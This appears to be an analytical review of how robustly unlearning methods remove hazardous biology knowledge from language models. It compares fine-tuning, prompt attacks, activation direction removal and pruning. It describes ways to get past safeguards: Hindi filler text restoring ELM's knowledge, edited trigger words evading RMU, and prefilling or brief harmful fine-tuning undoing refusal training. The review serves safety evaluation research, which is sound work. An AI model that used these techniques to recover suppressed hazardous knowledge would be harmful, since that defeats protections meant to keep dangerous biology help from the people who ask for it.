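The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update. The first row may contain another error. According to the appendix, this attack went through its 400 examples twice, which would take 50 steps at a batch size of 16, not 25.

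The single-step result is unaffected because it comes from the "Full 4" setting, with 64 examples. It also establishes part of the upper bound, because one fine-tuning step is already more successful than the best prompt attack on at least six of the eight best checkpoints.

The count of 64 out of 65 is less certain if fine-tuning is limited to 16 steps. It uses one LoRA result and one full fine-tuning result for each model, and the description does not specify which of the eight adversarial settings produced them. If longer runs gave the highest result on some models, the limit could produce more exceptions. It also makes it less certain that every method that preserved general usefulness could be made to regain more than 30 points. RMU, RMU+LAT and PB&J gained only 31 to 33 points under their strongest attack, so a slightly weaker one would bring them below 30.

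The correlation between benign fine-tuning and prompt attacks described in the previous section comes only from the larger budget, because the only benign setting in the list has 50 steps and 400 examples.

### TAR and the loss of fluency

TAR was the only method that mostly withstood fine-tuning. According to Che and colleagues, only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. That doesn't match their table, where the strongest tampering attack raises it by 8 points, from 28% to 36%. Rounding could account for only about one point of the difference. By either figure, TAR recovered far less than the other methods, and at least three of the four longer runs raised its score by no more than 10 points.

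However, the TAR model had almost entirely lost the ability to write fluent text. It scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, against 0.78 for the original model, and the lowest possible score is about 0.10, according to the model page that Che and colleagues published with the checkpoints. On that scale TAR kept about 3% of the original model's performance above the minimum:

(0.12 − 0.10) ÷ (0.78 − 0.10) ≈ 0.03.

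A model can resist attacks simply because it no longer works. A network with random weights would score about 25% on WMDP-Bio, and neither a prompt attack nor 16 steps of training on biology papers would change that score much. Its gains under every attack would be close to zero, but that wouldn't show that hazardous knowledge had been removed while the rest was kept. Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable" for this reason.

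Lost fluency does not fully explain TAR's resistance. GradDiff damaged fluency about as badly, yet tampering raised its WMDP-Bio score from 25% to 67%. The two models also had similar MMLU scores (52% for GradDiff and 54% for TAR), so both could still answer many ordinary multiple-choice questions. Something specific to TAR probably made its weights harder to retrain.

TAR's training procedure is the likely cause. At each of 200 training steps, TAR simulated an attacker who fine-tuned the model for 16 steps, then adjusted the weights to make that attack less effective. Five of the nine attacks in the evaluation took 16 steps or fewer, so much of the test resembled what the model had trained against. Such training might remove knowledge or only make it slower to recover, and a small gain under these attacks does not show which happened.

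TAR is the only case in the table where fine-tuning gave a low upper bound. The best prompt result was also low, at 29%, as an evaluator would hope. But this is a single case, and no developer would release this model.

### A ceiling is not a ranking

Suppose a developer must choose between RMU and representation rerouting for a chatbot. Tampering raises the RMU model to 57% and the rerouting model to 66%, which favours RMU. But the best prompt attack raises RMU to 34% and rerouting to 28%. Since the chatbot's users can only type prompts, rerouting looks like the better choice. The tampering score is a ceiling on the prompt-attack score for both models, but choosing the model with the lower ceiling would still be the wrong decision.

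The gains in the table can show whether this reversal is typical. The calculation that follows is not from the paper. Let *x* be a method's prompt gain and *y* its tampering gain. Their correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and Σ means adding up over the methods. For the eight unlearned models, the average prompt gain is 4.5 points and the average tampering gain is 33.6 points.

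| Method | *x* − x̄ | *y* − ȳ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | −2.5 | 8.4 | −20.9 |
| RMU | 3.5 | −2.6 | −9.2 |
| RMU+LAT | 2.5 | −1.6 | −4.1 |
| RepNoise | −3.5 | 2.4 | −8.3 |
| ELM | 9.5 | 13.4 | 127.1 |
| Representation rerouting | −2.5 | 6.4 | −15.9 |
| TAR | −3.5 | −25.6 | 89.7 |
| PB&J | −3.5 | −0.6 | 2.2 |

The products add up to 160.5, the squares of the first column to 158 and the squares of the second to 961.9. So

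*r* = 160.5 ÷ √(158 × 961.9) ≈ 0.41.

The apparent moderate agreement comes entirely from ELM and TAR. ELM has the largest gain under both kinds of attack, while TAR has the smallest tampering gain and is tied for the smallest prompt gain. Their two products add up to about 217, while those of the other six methods add up to about −56.

Without ELM and TAR, the average gains become 3.5 and 35.7 points. Recalculating around these averages gives

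*r* = −44 ÷ √(49.5 × 101.3) ≈ −0.62.

Among these six methods, the ones more vulnerable to tampering tended to be less vulnerable to prompts. Of the 15 pairs they form, two have equal prompt gains, and nine of the other 13 fit this pattern.

Neither coefficient is a reliable estimate. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.87 for the eight methods and from about −0.95 to 0.38 for the six. Four of the six prompt gains are only 1 or 2 points, which is within the range of random error. The six-method coefficient also depends on which two methods are excluded. Removing TAR and GradDiff, the two that lost fluency, instead of ELM and TAR changes it from −0.62 to 0.47, mainly because ELM is back in the sample. Using the share of the lost score that each attack recovered does not resolve the problem, because the coefficients still have opposite signs,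 at 0.34 for all eight methods and −0.71 without ELM and TAR.

The data therefore fit either a positive or a negative relation between the two kinds of gain. The evidence for the ceiling is much stronger, because it depends on differences of 7 to 40 points within each model rather than on small differences between models.

### What the ceiling means for a closed model

For the seven methods other than TAR, the best tampering attack left scores 23 to 40 points higher than the best prompt attack did, with an average difference of 32 points. Tampering raised the score 3 to 36 times as much as prompting did. If users can only type prompts, the ceiling overestimates what the study's prompt attacks achieved by these margins.

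The overestimate may be smaller for the best possible prompt, because nobody knows what that prompt is. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested ten rewordings, translations and additions on the final released checkpoint of each of the eight methods. Most had little effect, but putting a passage of Hindi placeholder text before each question raised ELM's score from 32.5% to 54.7%.

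The passage is filler text of the kind designers use to test page layouts. It contains no biology and was not optimized for the questions, so it could not have supplied the answers. Yet it produced a gain of 22 points, compared with 14 for the best of the original five prompt attacks. Jang and colleagues also found the effect in ELM models built on other base models.

Fine-tuning, the best tampering attack, had raised ELM's score to 71%, so an evaluator who relied on it would already have treated the new prompt's 54.7% as possible. One who relied on the original prompt attacks would have expected at most 38%. With the new prompt, fine-tuning's apparent overestimate of prompt-attack success on ELM fell from 33 points to about 16. The comparison between the two studies is approximate, because Che and colleagues report a starting score of 24% for their best ELM checkpoint, which may not be the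 last one.

On the other seven methods, none of the ten changes raised the score by 4 points or more. Six of those methods also had a high ceiling, between 57% and 67%, and so far that caution has not proved necessary.

A simple rule shows what this would mean in practice. Suppose an evaluator approves a model for a chat service only if its WMDP-Bio score stays below 40% under attack:

- With the original prompt attacks, all eight methods pass.
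- With the tampering attacks, only TAR passes.
- With the original prompt attacks and the Hindi passage, every method except ELM passes.

The tampering rule correctly rejects ELM. It also rejects six methods that no prompt in either study pushed past the limit, and it approves a model that can hardly write. An evaluator could rule out that model by testing usefulness separately, but the six doubtful rejections would remain.

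An evaluator could guess, without running any attack, that prompts are unlikely to raise an unlearned model far above the original model's score of 70%. The tampering scores for the seven methods other than TAR average 65%, so fine-tuning lowers this assumed worst case by only about 5 points on average. For most of these models, fine-tuning also provides evidence that the knowledge is still there, which the original model's score alone could not provide.

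The fine-tuning gain is a more useful ceiling when it is low. If a competent fine-tuning attack recovers little from a model that otherwise works well, prompts will probably recover little too. Casper suggests using this kind of result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. When the fine-tuning gain is high, the prompt gain could be anything from 1 point, as for PB&J, to the 22 points that the Hindi passage recovered from ELM.

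Whether to accept so much caution depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. For a model that might give real help to someone making a biological weapon, missing a prompt that works could be far worse than delaying a release or adding other safeguards. For less dangerous knowledge, a rule that rejects nearly every unlearned model has little practical value. The bound is also less dependable with unfamiliar prompts. It held on 60 of the 65 models against attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, down from 64.

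Some models that developers call closed can be attacked with more than prompts. A company may let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, or someone may steal the weights. Fine-tuning is then an attack the model could face, and the high scores in the tampering column are no longer an overestimate.

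## Tests with attacks from outside the original suite

The five prompt attacks are used to represent prompts that nobody has thought of yet. But the researchers who compared them with tampering also chose them, and left out two kinds of attack that never worked. A fairer test uses an attack or questions from elsewhere. Che and colleagues ran one test with a secret attack and another with a different set of questions. Jang and colleagues separately tried rewritten prompts on some of the same models.

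| Test | Attack | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's attack | New and secret | WMDP-Bio | The same 65 |
| UK institute's biology evaluation | None | New | The same suite |
| Rewritten prompts | New | WMDP-Bio, reworded or with text added | The last checkpoint from each method, and several other releases |

### A secret attack

Staff from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, helped write the study and contributed a proprietary prompt attack. These co-authors, the "red team", knew how the attack worked, while the other co-authors, the "blue team", had no access to it. The attack otherwise used the same data and approach as the other prompt attacks.

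The blue team therefore could not have adjusted its tampering attacks to agree with this one. Two attacks may still appear to agree for other reasons. For example, many checkpoints share a training run, and a barely unlearned model has little to regain.

Tampering gains correlated less strongly with this attack than with the original five. Che and colleagues write that pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with it, with p values near zero, though the caption to their plots mentions only benign fine-tuning. Neither statement includes the embedding and latent attacks, which had correlated with the original prompts. Some weakening was to be expected, because the researchers had identified the four promising tampering attacks by their correlation with the original prompts, and part of any correlation found that way is due to chance and will not recur with a new attack.

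The upper bound also became less reliable. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the original prompts on 64 of the 65 models, but did at least as well as the institute's attack on only 60. Fine-tuning failed more often even though it had to match the gain from a single attack rather than the highest of five gains.

It follows that the institute's attack sometimes recovered more than the whole original suite. It did better than fine-tuning on five models, and on at least four of those, fine-tuning had matched or beaten all the original prompts. For those four,

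institute's attack > fine-tuning ≥ best of the five original prompts.

An evaluator who ran only the original prompt attacks would have underestimated what a prompt could recover from these models. Adding fine-tuning might have reduced the underestimate but would not have eliminated it.

If the 65 models were independent, five exceptions would be compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 15% at 95% confidence, compared with 7% for a single exception. The models are not independent, so which ones are exceptions matters more than how many there are. If all five were late checkpoints of one method, the bound would fail for that method, whereas five early checkpoints that had lost little biology knowledge would be of little concern. Che and colleagues do not discuss which of these happened.

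### A different biology test

The institute also has its own evaluation of dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Che and colleagues used it to test whether tampering gains on WMDP-Bio help predict a model's performance on other questions.

A simple correlation between tampering gains and the institute's scores would have been misleading. Scores on WMDP-Bio and on the institute's evaluation correlate at 0.64, presumably because a model that has lost a lot of biology knowledge does badly on both. A tampering attack can also recover more from such a model. Tampering gains would therefore correlate with the institute's scores even if the gains added no information beyond the ordinary WMDP-Bio score.

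The researchers dealt with this by predicting residuals. They fitted a straight line that estimates a model's score on the institute's evaluation, *y*, from its WMDP-Bio score, *x*. The residual is the part of the score that the line misses:

residual = *y* − (*a* + *bx*),

where *a* and *b* are the intercept and slope of the line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.5. Two models that both score 30% on WMDP-Bio should then score 25% on the institute's evaluation. If one scores 33% and the other 19%, their residuals are 8 and −6. A tampering attack that carries information about the second test should give different gains on these two models, although their WMDP-Bio scores are equal.

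Most tampering attacks failed this test because their gains correlated only weakly with the residuals. The exceptions were again pruning and benign fine-tuning. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variation in the institute's scores, which leaves about 59% unexplained, although some of that is random error.

For adversarial fine-tuning, however, the method itself may be partly to blame. As Che and colleagues describe it, they took the influence of the WMDP-Bio score out of the institute's scores but not out of the tampering gains. Residuals have no correlation with the score used to calculate them, so any part of a gain that merely reflects a model's WMDP-Bio score cannot help to predict them. If *r* is the correlation between the gain and the WMDP-Bio score before the attack, the correlation between the gain and the residuals cannot exceed

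√(1 − *r*²).

Adversarial fine-tuning returns most models to about the same score, which makes *r* strongly negative. If *r* were −0.9, the limit would be √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, no matter how informative the attack was about the second test. Pruning and benign fine-tuning may have done better partly because their gains depend less on the starting score.

The experiment also relates the gain from attacks on one test to the score on another test without an attack. A more direct experiment would run the same attacks on both tests and check whether models with large gains on one also have large gains on the other.

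The paper's main text and appendix disagree about which plots show these results. The main text cites a figure for the secret attack. The appendix cites the same figure for the residuals, and cites the residual plot for the 0.64 correlation. The captions support the main text, and the mix-up does not affect the numbers. But anyone who follows the appendix's references will mistake results from a new attack for results on new questions, which makes prediction across tests look better than it was.

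### Across attacks and across tasks

Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks. The distinction matters because evaluators use WMDP-Bio only as a safe substitute for testing whether a model could help someone do harm.

Several things could make a prediction hold for a new attack but fail for a new task. Two attacks scored on the same questions can both benefit from anything that makes the model better at those questions, including better handling of the multiple-choice format. The unlearning runs also trained on passages collected for WMDP. They may have suppressed the knowledge in those passages while hardly affecting related knowledge that the institute's evaluation covers. A tampering attack on WMDP-Bio would then measure how easily the suppression can be reversed, which has little bearing on knowledge that was never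 suppressed.

Suppose an evaluator prunes an unlearned model and its WMDP-Bio score rises by only 2 points. This is some evidence that an unfamiliar prompt will also raise the score only slightly. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model could help plan a laboratory procedure. To find that out, the evaluator would have to attack the model and test it on that kind of planning.

### Rewritten questions and filler text

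Jang and colleagues varied how they presented the WMDP-Bio questions, using prompts based on those in Doshi and Stickland's *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) rather than a computer search for effective strings. Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded each question by turning it into a conversation or a poem, removing the technical terms, replacing them with letters such as X and Y, or translating the question. Other prompts kept the original wording and put irrelevant text in English, Latin or Hindi before it.

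According to the paper's abstract, Hindi filler text brought ELM back to 57.3%. That figure is for a model based on Zephyr-7B, which scored 66.5% before unlearning, not for one of the 65 Llama models. The researchers compared the eight methods using Llama checkpoints that Che and colleagues had released, and the 54.7% in the previous section comes from those checkpoints. They also tested ELM models that ELM's developers had built on four base models. The table gives scores in percent, taking the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

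| Model under ELM | No added text | English text | Latin text | Hindi text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 30.2 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 55.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5 | 40.8 | 34.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (ELM's developers) | 33.0 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (from the 65) | 32.5 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 54.7 |

Hindi text added 18 to 25 points in every row, so the weakness belongs to ELM and not to one training run. A foreign language is not enough by itself. Latin did little on most of the models, and when Jang and colleagues translated the questions into Hindi, ELM on Zephyr-7B scored only 29%. They do not know why the Hindi passage works, but they suggest looking at how the model splits it into tokens.

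The attack in the original study most similar to this prompt was translation, which Che and colleagues dropped because it never worked. Translation also mostly failed for Jang and colleagues. An evaluator could reasonably have concluded from those failures that other languages were not worth pursuing, and would then have missed the most effective prompt known for ELM.

No other method showed a comparable recovery. The next table covers the eight Llama checkpoints. The researchers used TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU, to check that the models still worked.

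| Method | Original questions | Hindi text added | Best of ten changes | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 27.4 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 45.6 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| RMU+LAT | 30.0 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 37.2 |
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| PB&J | 32.3 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 61.2 |

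Apart from ELM, the largest gains range from 0.2 to 3.9 points. Most of these are small enough to result from random error and picking the best of ten results.

Jang and colleagues note that TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU+LAT may resist prompts partly because they have lost general ability. This applies most to RepNoise, whose last checkpoint scored 37% on TinyMMLU, while its best checkpoint scored 59% on the full MMLU. The researchers count RMU among the methods that kept their general ability, but it scored only 3 points higher than RMU+LAT, which is too small a difference to be meaningful on a 100-question test.

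### Written answers, letter probabilities and probes

A low score can hide knowledge if the model knows the answer but doesn't give it in the expected form. Jang and colleagues therefore measured knowledge in three ways:

- The output measure accepts an answer only if the next token the model writes is A, B, C or D.
- The logit measure ignores what the model writes and takes whichever of the four letters has the highest logit, the raw score from which the model calculates its probabilities.
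- The probe measure uses a small classifier trained to predict the correct answer from the model's activations, one layer at a time.

The difference between the first two was large for RMU on Zephyr-7B. The model gave a valid letter for only 37% of the original questions, and 39% of those answers were correct. On the other 63% of questions, its preferred letter was correct 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The overall score combines the two groups:

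0.37 × 39% + 0.63 × 25% ≈ 30%.

So RMU's failure to name a letter was not masking correct answers. But a score of 39% on nearly 500 questions is too far above 25% to be chance, so some biology knowledge was accessible on those questions without any attack.

Counting only valid letters can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Latin filler raised RMU's share of valid answers from 37% to 47%. The model's output score rose from 14% to 19%, while its logit score rose only from 30% to 33%. Most of the extra correct answers came from the model giving a valid letter more often.

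This probably explains part of an earlier result. Doshi and Stickland found that rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold for RMU and another method, LLMU. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it must have started below 10% in those cases. That is far worse than guessing on four-choice questions, most likely because the models often gave no valid answer. When Jang and colleagues tried five worked examples, they recovered no significant knowledge.

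ELM's recovery is different because all three measures show it. With Hindi text, ELM on Zephyr-7B gave a valid letter 99% of the time and scored 57% on both outputs and logits, and the probes also detected the answers in its activations. The output score before the attack is unclear, because the published row for the original questions repeats five values from the row for Vietnamese translations. That row's score of 18.3% also does not fit its other values, which imply about 29%. The logit score before the attack was 30%, so Hindi text recovered roughly three quarters of what ELM had suppressed.

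### What fine-tuning had indicated about ELM

Fine-tuning had already shown that ELM's knowledge was recoverable, but the same was true of nearly every method. ELM's tampering gain was the largest, but only 5 points above GradDiff's, so an evaluator would have had little reason to expect a Hindi passage to work on ELM and fail on GradDiff.

The original prompt attacks better indicated which method to examine, because they clearly raised ELM's score the most. But they also made RMU look like the second most vulnerable method, yet none of the ten rewritten prompts raised RMU's score by as much as 3 points.

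A correlation would add little here because seven of the eight new gains are close to zero, so the coefficient would depend almost entirely on ELM's result. It would be more useful to check whether pruning or benign fine-tuning singles out ELM on these same checkpoints, since those two attacks best predicted the results of the institute's secret prompt.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to other base models. Jang and colleagues found that results varied little between model families, but most of their evidence for this concerns ELM. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) applied five methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B and recorded each model's highest score under a range of prompt attacks, including optimised strings and manipulated conversations.

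| Method | Llama-3-8B, before → after | Zephyr-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0 → 28.1 | 31.7 → 36.4 |
| ELM | 33.2 → 49.1 | 26.6 → 54.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 → 54.2 | 25.3 → 51.7 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 → 60.1 | 45.6 → 41.4 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 → 62.5 | 30.7 → 47.4 |

NPO and SimNPO adapt a technique for training on human preferences so that it discourages unwanted answers. Prompts raised SimNPO's score by 34 points on Llama. On Zephyr, every attack left SimNPO below its score on the plain questions, although it also had less to recover. Across the five methods, the gains on the two base models have a correlation of about −0.08. Five methods are too few to estimate the correlation reliably, but the SimNPO result is a reason not to assume that a ranking from one base model will hold on another.

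### Whether RMU removes knowledge

Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU and TAR robustly remove knowledge. Their evidence for RMU is that its scores stayed steady when the prompts were rewritten and that the probes detected no meaningful information in its activations.

This is good evidence that RMU resists rewritten prompts, but fine-tuning results contradict the claim that it removes knowledge. The strongest tampering attack raised the best RMU checkpoint's score from 26% to 57%, though that attack may have used biology papers, which could have taught the model some of the answers. Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data also almost completely restored the performance of models unlearned with RMU and LLMU. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an experiment in which ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities. Unrelated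 text cannot supply the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so the model must have kept the knowledge in its weights.

The failed probes are consistent with this. RMU scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, and a probe takes those same activations as input. Its failure confirms that the training worked as intended, but a probe does not test the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a small change is apparently enough to stop the scrambling.

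Diamant and colleagues similarly call RMU's erasure robust, because prompts raised the Llama model's score to only 28.1%. They did not test fine-tuning attacks. They also hold that no method should be able to recover knowledge a model has truly unlearned, and by that standard the fine-tuning results count against RMU.

Their Llama version of RMU had also lost much more than hazardous knowledge. It scored 26% on 100 harmless questions from neighbouring areas of biology, all of which the original model had answered correctly, and its MMLU score fell from 60% to 40%. Most attempts to prompt such a model for biology knowledge will fail because it can hardly answer any biology questions. The Zephyr version kept more of its harmless biology knowledge, scoring 47% on the neighbouring questions and losing almost nothing on MMLU. The attacks raised its score on hazardous questions somewhat further,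 to 36.4%.

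## Activation attacks and fine-tuning on the same unlearned models

RMU resisted rewritten prompts far better than it resisted fine-tuning. An activation attack doesn't change the weights, so it helps locate the weakness. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran all three kinds of attack on the same models in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*.

### Three models under five attacks

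All three models come from Zephyr-7B. One is the RMU model that Li and colleagues released. Łucki and colleagues trained the other two, one with NPO and one with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For hazardous questions, the better answer was a refusal. The DPO model serves as a comparison, since refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge.

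The attacks were:

- Fine-tuning, which trained LoRA weights on 5 to 1,000 examples, with three passes through them.
- Direction removal, which deletes one direction from the activations at each layer. The paper calls it orthogonalization.
- Enhanced GCG, a search for a string of at least 100 tokens to place before each question. The search favours strings that make the model's activations resemble those of the original model.
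- Targeted pruning, which sets to zero the weights that matter for hazardous text but not for general questions. These were 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights.
- The logit lens, which changes nothing. It converts the activations at one layer directly into scores for the letters A to D.

For direction removal, the researchers ran the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions and took the difference between their average activations at each layer. Let *r* be that difference, scaled to length 1. The attack then replaces each activation *h* with

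*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*,

which deletes the part of *h* that lies along *r* and leaves the rest alone.

The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Original model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Direction removal | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
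| Enhanced GCG | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Targeted pruning | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

For RMU, fine-tuning on ten passages from general biology papers restored 31.7 of the 34.5 points that unlearning had removed, or 92%. Direction removal restored all 34.5 and exceeded the original score by 0.3 points, or about four of the 1,273 questions. Direction removal involves no training, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

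Fine-tuning, direction removal, enhanced GCG and pruning all produced their largest gain on RMU and their smallest on NPO. If the attacks' results were unrelated, all four would produce the same order of the three models by chance once in 216 times. All three models had lost between 34 and 37 points, so differences in how much they had to regain can't explain the agreement. Still, this is only three models, and NPO may have been hard to attack because of something specific to that training run.

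Łucki and colleagues interpret NPO's smaller gains as "signs of deep unlearning." But fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models, which suggests that NPO made the knowledge slower to recover but did not remove it. For NPO and DPO, the fine-tuning examples were multiple-choice questions with correct answers, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format.

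### Where the attacks disagree

The logit lens ranks the models differently, with the smallest gain on RMU and the largest on DPO. Like the probes that failed on RMU, it reads the activations that RMU scrambles. An evaluator who used only the logit lens would have picked RMU as the safest of the three models, although direction removal completely reversed its unlearning.

Small changes to an attack can also change how the unlearning methods rank. An outsider may not have the original model, so Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions again using only the unlearned model, by comparing its activations on hazardous and harmless text. With Wikipedia as the harmless text, RMU gained 22.6 points, and DPO and NPO gained 19.9 each. With MMLU questions instead, DPO gained the most (28.2 points), followed by RMU (24.7) and NPO (12.7). DPO's result with the original model available is also somewhat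 uncertain, because the main results give 50.7% and the appendix gives 56.1% for what appears to be the same attack.

The format of the prompt also affects the results. When the researchers wrapped the questions in the markers a chat program adds, DPO overtook RMU under fine-tuning, gaining 30.7 points against 28.6. One optimised string brought accuracy to 51.4% with those markers and 31.2% without them.

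On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, RMU again gained the most accuracy under all four attacks that change something, but unlearning had also lowered its accuracy the most. The order of NPO and DPO varied between attacks, mostly with differences of about a point. Removing directions at every layer reduced the NPO model's MMLU score to 25.6%, about the level of guessing.

The disagreement between studies is larger. Diamant and colleagues included enhanced GCG among their prompt attacks, but their best result on a Zephyr model with RMU was 36.4%, compared with 53.9% here. Their NPO model reached 51.7%, so RMU looked much safer than NPO against prompt attacks, the opposite of what Łucki and colleagues found. The two NPO models came from different training runs, which may explain part of this. For RMU, the search itself is the more likely explanation. Earlier researchers had reported that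 ordinary GCG failed on RMU, and it worked only after changes to the search objective.

### The same attacks on models trained to avoid toxic text

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) applied relearning, direction removal and enhanced GCG to models trained not to produce toxic text. The paper's method, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless continuations by their activations, and trains the language model to make the two indistinguishable. The paper compared REPO with NPO, DPO, RMU and circuit breakers, a method that works like representation rerouting.

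The table shows the average toxicity of text that GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model, produced on prompts designed to elicit toxic text, as estimated by an automated tool. The model scored 0.513 before detoxification. The relearning attack used ten toxic examples.

| Method | Before attack | Relearning | Direction removal | Enhanced GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.308 | 0.208 |
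| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.347 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.315 | 0.660 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.525 | 0.389 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.335 | 0.393 |

REPO has the lowest toxicity after every attack, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the attack. DPO is second best after direction removal and worst after enhanced GCG. Direction removal hardly changes the toxicity of the circuit breakers model, while relearning makes that model more toxic than the original.

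Rank correlations between the attacks, which are not from the paper, depend on whether they use final scores or attack gains:

| Pair of attacks | Final scores | Attack gains |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning and direction removal | 0.82 | −0.50 |
| Relearning and enhanced GCG | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Direction removal and enhanced GCG | 0.21 | −0.30 |

With five methods, only a perfect rank correlation would be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these values can't establish a relation in either direction. They do show how much the starting score matters. REPO's final score was low because it started low, even though direction removal raised it by 0.102, more than it raised the scores of DPO or circuit breakers.

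The same problem is clearer in results on Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Direction removal raised each method's toxicity by at most 0.004, and enhanced GCG by at most 0.033. The five methods have the same order by final score under both attacks, but they also had that order before any attack. Relearning with toxic examples changed the order by moving RMU from third to last.

Toxicity is also a different target from biology knowledge. Ten toxic examples can teach a model to write toxic text, so a score above the original model's can't be attributed to recovery alone. Fine-tuning on harmless examples, which nearly undid RMU on biology, never raised a toxicity score on GPT-2 Medium by more than 0.015. The harmless examples used on GPT-2 Medium were the non-toxic continuations that detoxification had trained the models to prefer, so they may have reinforced the detoxification. The choice of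 fine-tuning data can matter even when the target is knowledge. In tests on fictitious authors, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model could withstand fine-tuning on retain-set text and still return most of the forgotten content once the attacker added forget-set text.

### Why different attacks might expose the same weakness

One explanation for the agreement among attacks is that unlearning adds a thin change on top of knowledge that stays in place. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes gradient-based unlearning this way, as a new course of training that leaves the underlying representations largely intact. In the simplest version, hazardous text produces the activation

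unlearned activation = original activation + *v*,

where *v* is a disturbance that stops later layers from using the knowledge. Direction removal subtracts *v*, fine-tuning changes the weights that produce it, and a suitable prompt avoids triggering it. Any of these would expose the same knowledge.

RMU comes close to this description because its training pushes activations on hazardous text toward one fixed vector. It changes only the weights around layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, and Łucki and colleagues recovered all the lost accuracy by removing directions at only those three layers. Removing a single direction at layer 7 brought accuracy to 56.7%. For NPO and DPO, the same attack on a single layer reached at most about 38%, so their changes are more spread out.

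Another experiment connects the activation attack to a prompt attack. The researchers looked for the words in each question whose activations aligned with RMU's direction, then inserted spaces and symbols into those words until the alignment fell below a threshold. On the edited questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model. Inserting symbols at regular intervals had done little. The edits that worked on RMU also raised the scores of the NPO and DPO models. Jang and colleagues' poems and conversations were fluent rewordings and may have kept the words that triggered the disturbance.

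The choice of vector seems to matter little for forgetting. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, pushed Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous text toward a random direction in one model and toward a direction associated with truthfulness in another. The WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 25.6% in the first model and 28.2% in the second. The second model also improved on a test of truthful answers, from 39.0% to 44.9%. One would expect these results if the added signal masks the knowledge without removing it.

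*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, across 11 models made from Llama-3.1-8B, those whose internal structure had changed more on the targeted material during unlearning tended to regain more when fine-tuned, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Two versions of RMU, which had changed a lot on this material and little elsewhere, regained 27 and 30 points. Part of the correlation is automatic, because models that unlearning had barely altered had almost nothing to regain, and some of the models that seemed resistant had collapsed.

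### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusal training may have a similar weakness. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Even a model without safety training will usually go on to refuse if its response begins with "I cannot". One such model, the base version of Llama-2-7B, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

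Attackers can exploit this shortcut in several ways. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a harmful response and lets the model continue. Methods such as GCG usually optimise a prompt to elicit an opening like "Sure, here is". Unusual sampling settings can produce a different opening by chance. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also has its largest effect on the first few tokens, and six training steps raised the harmful response rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

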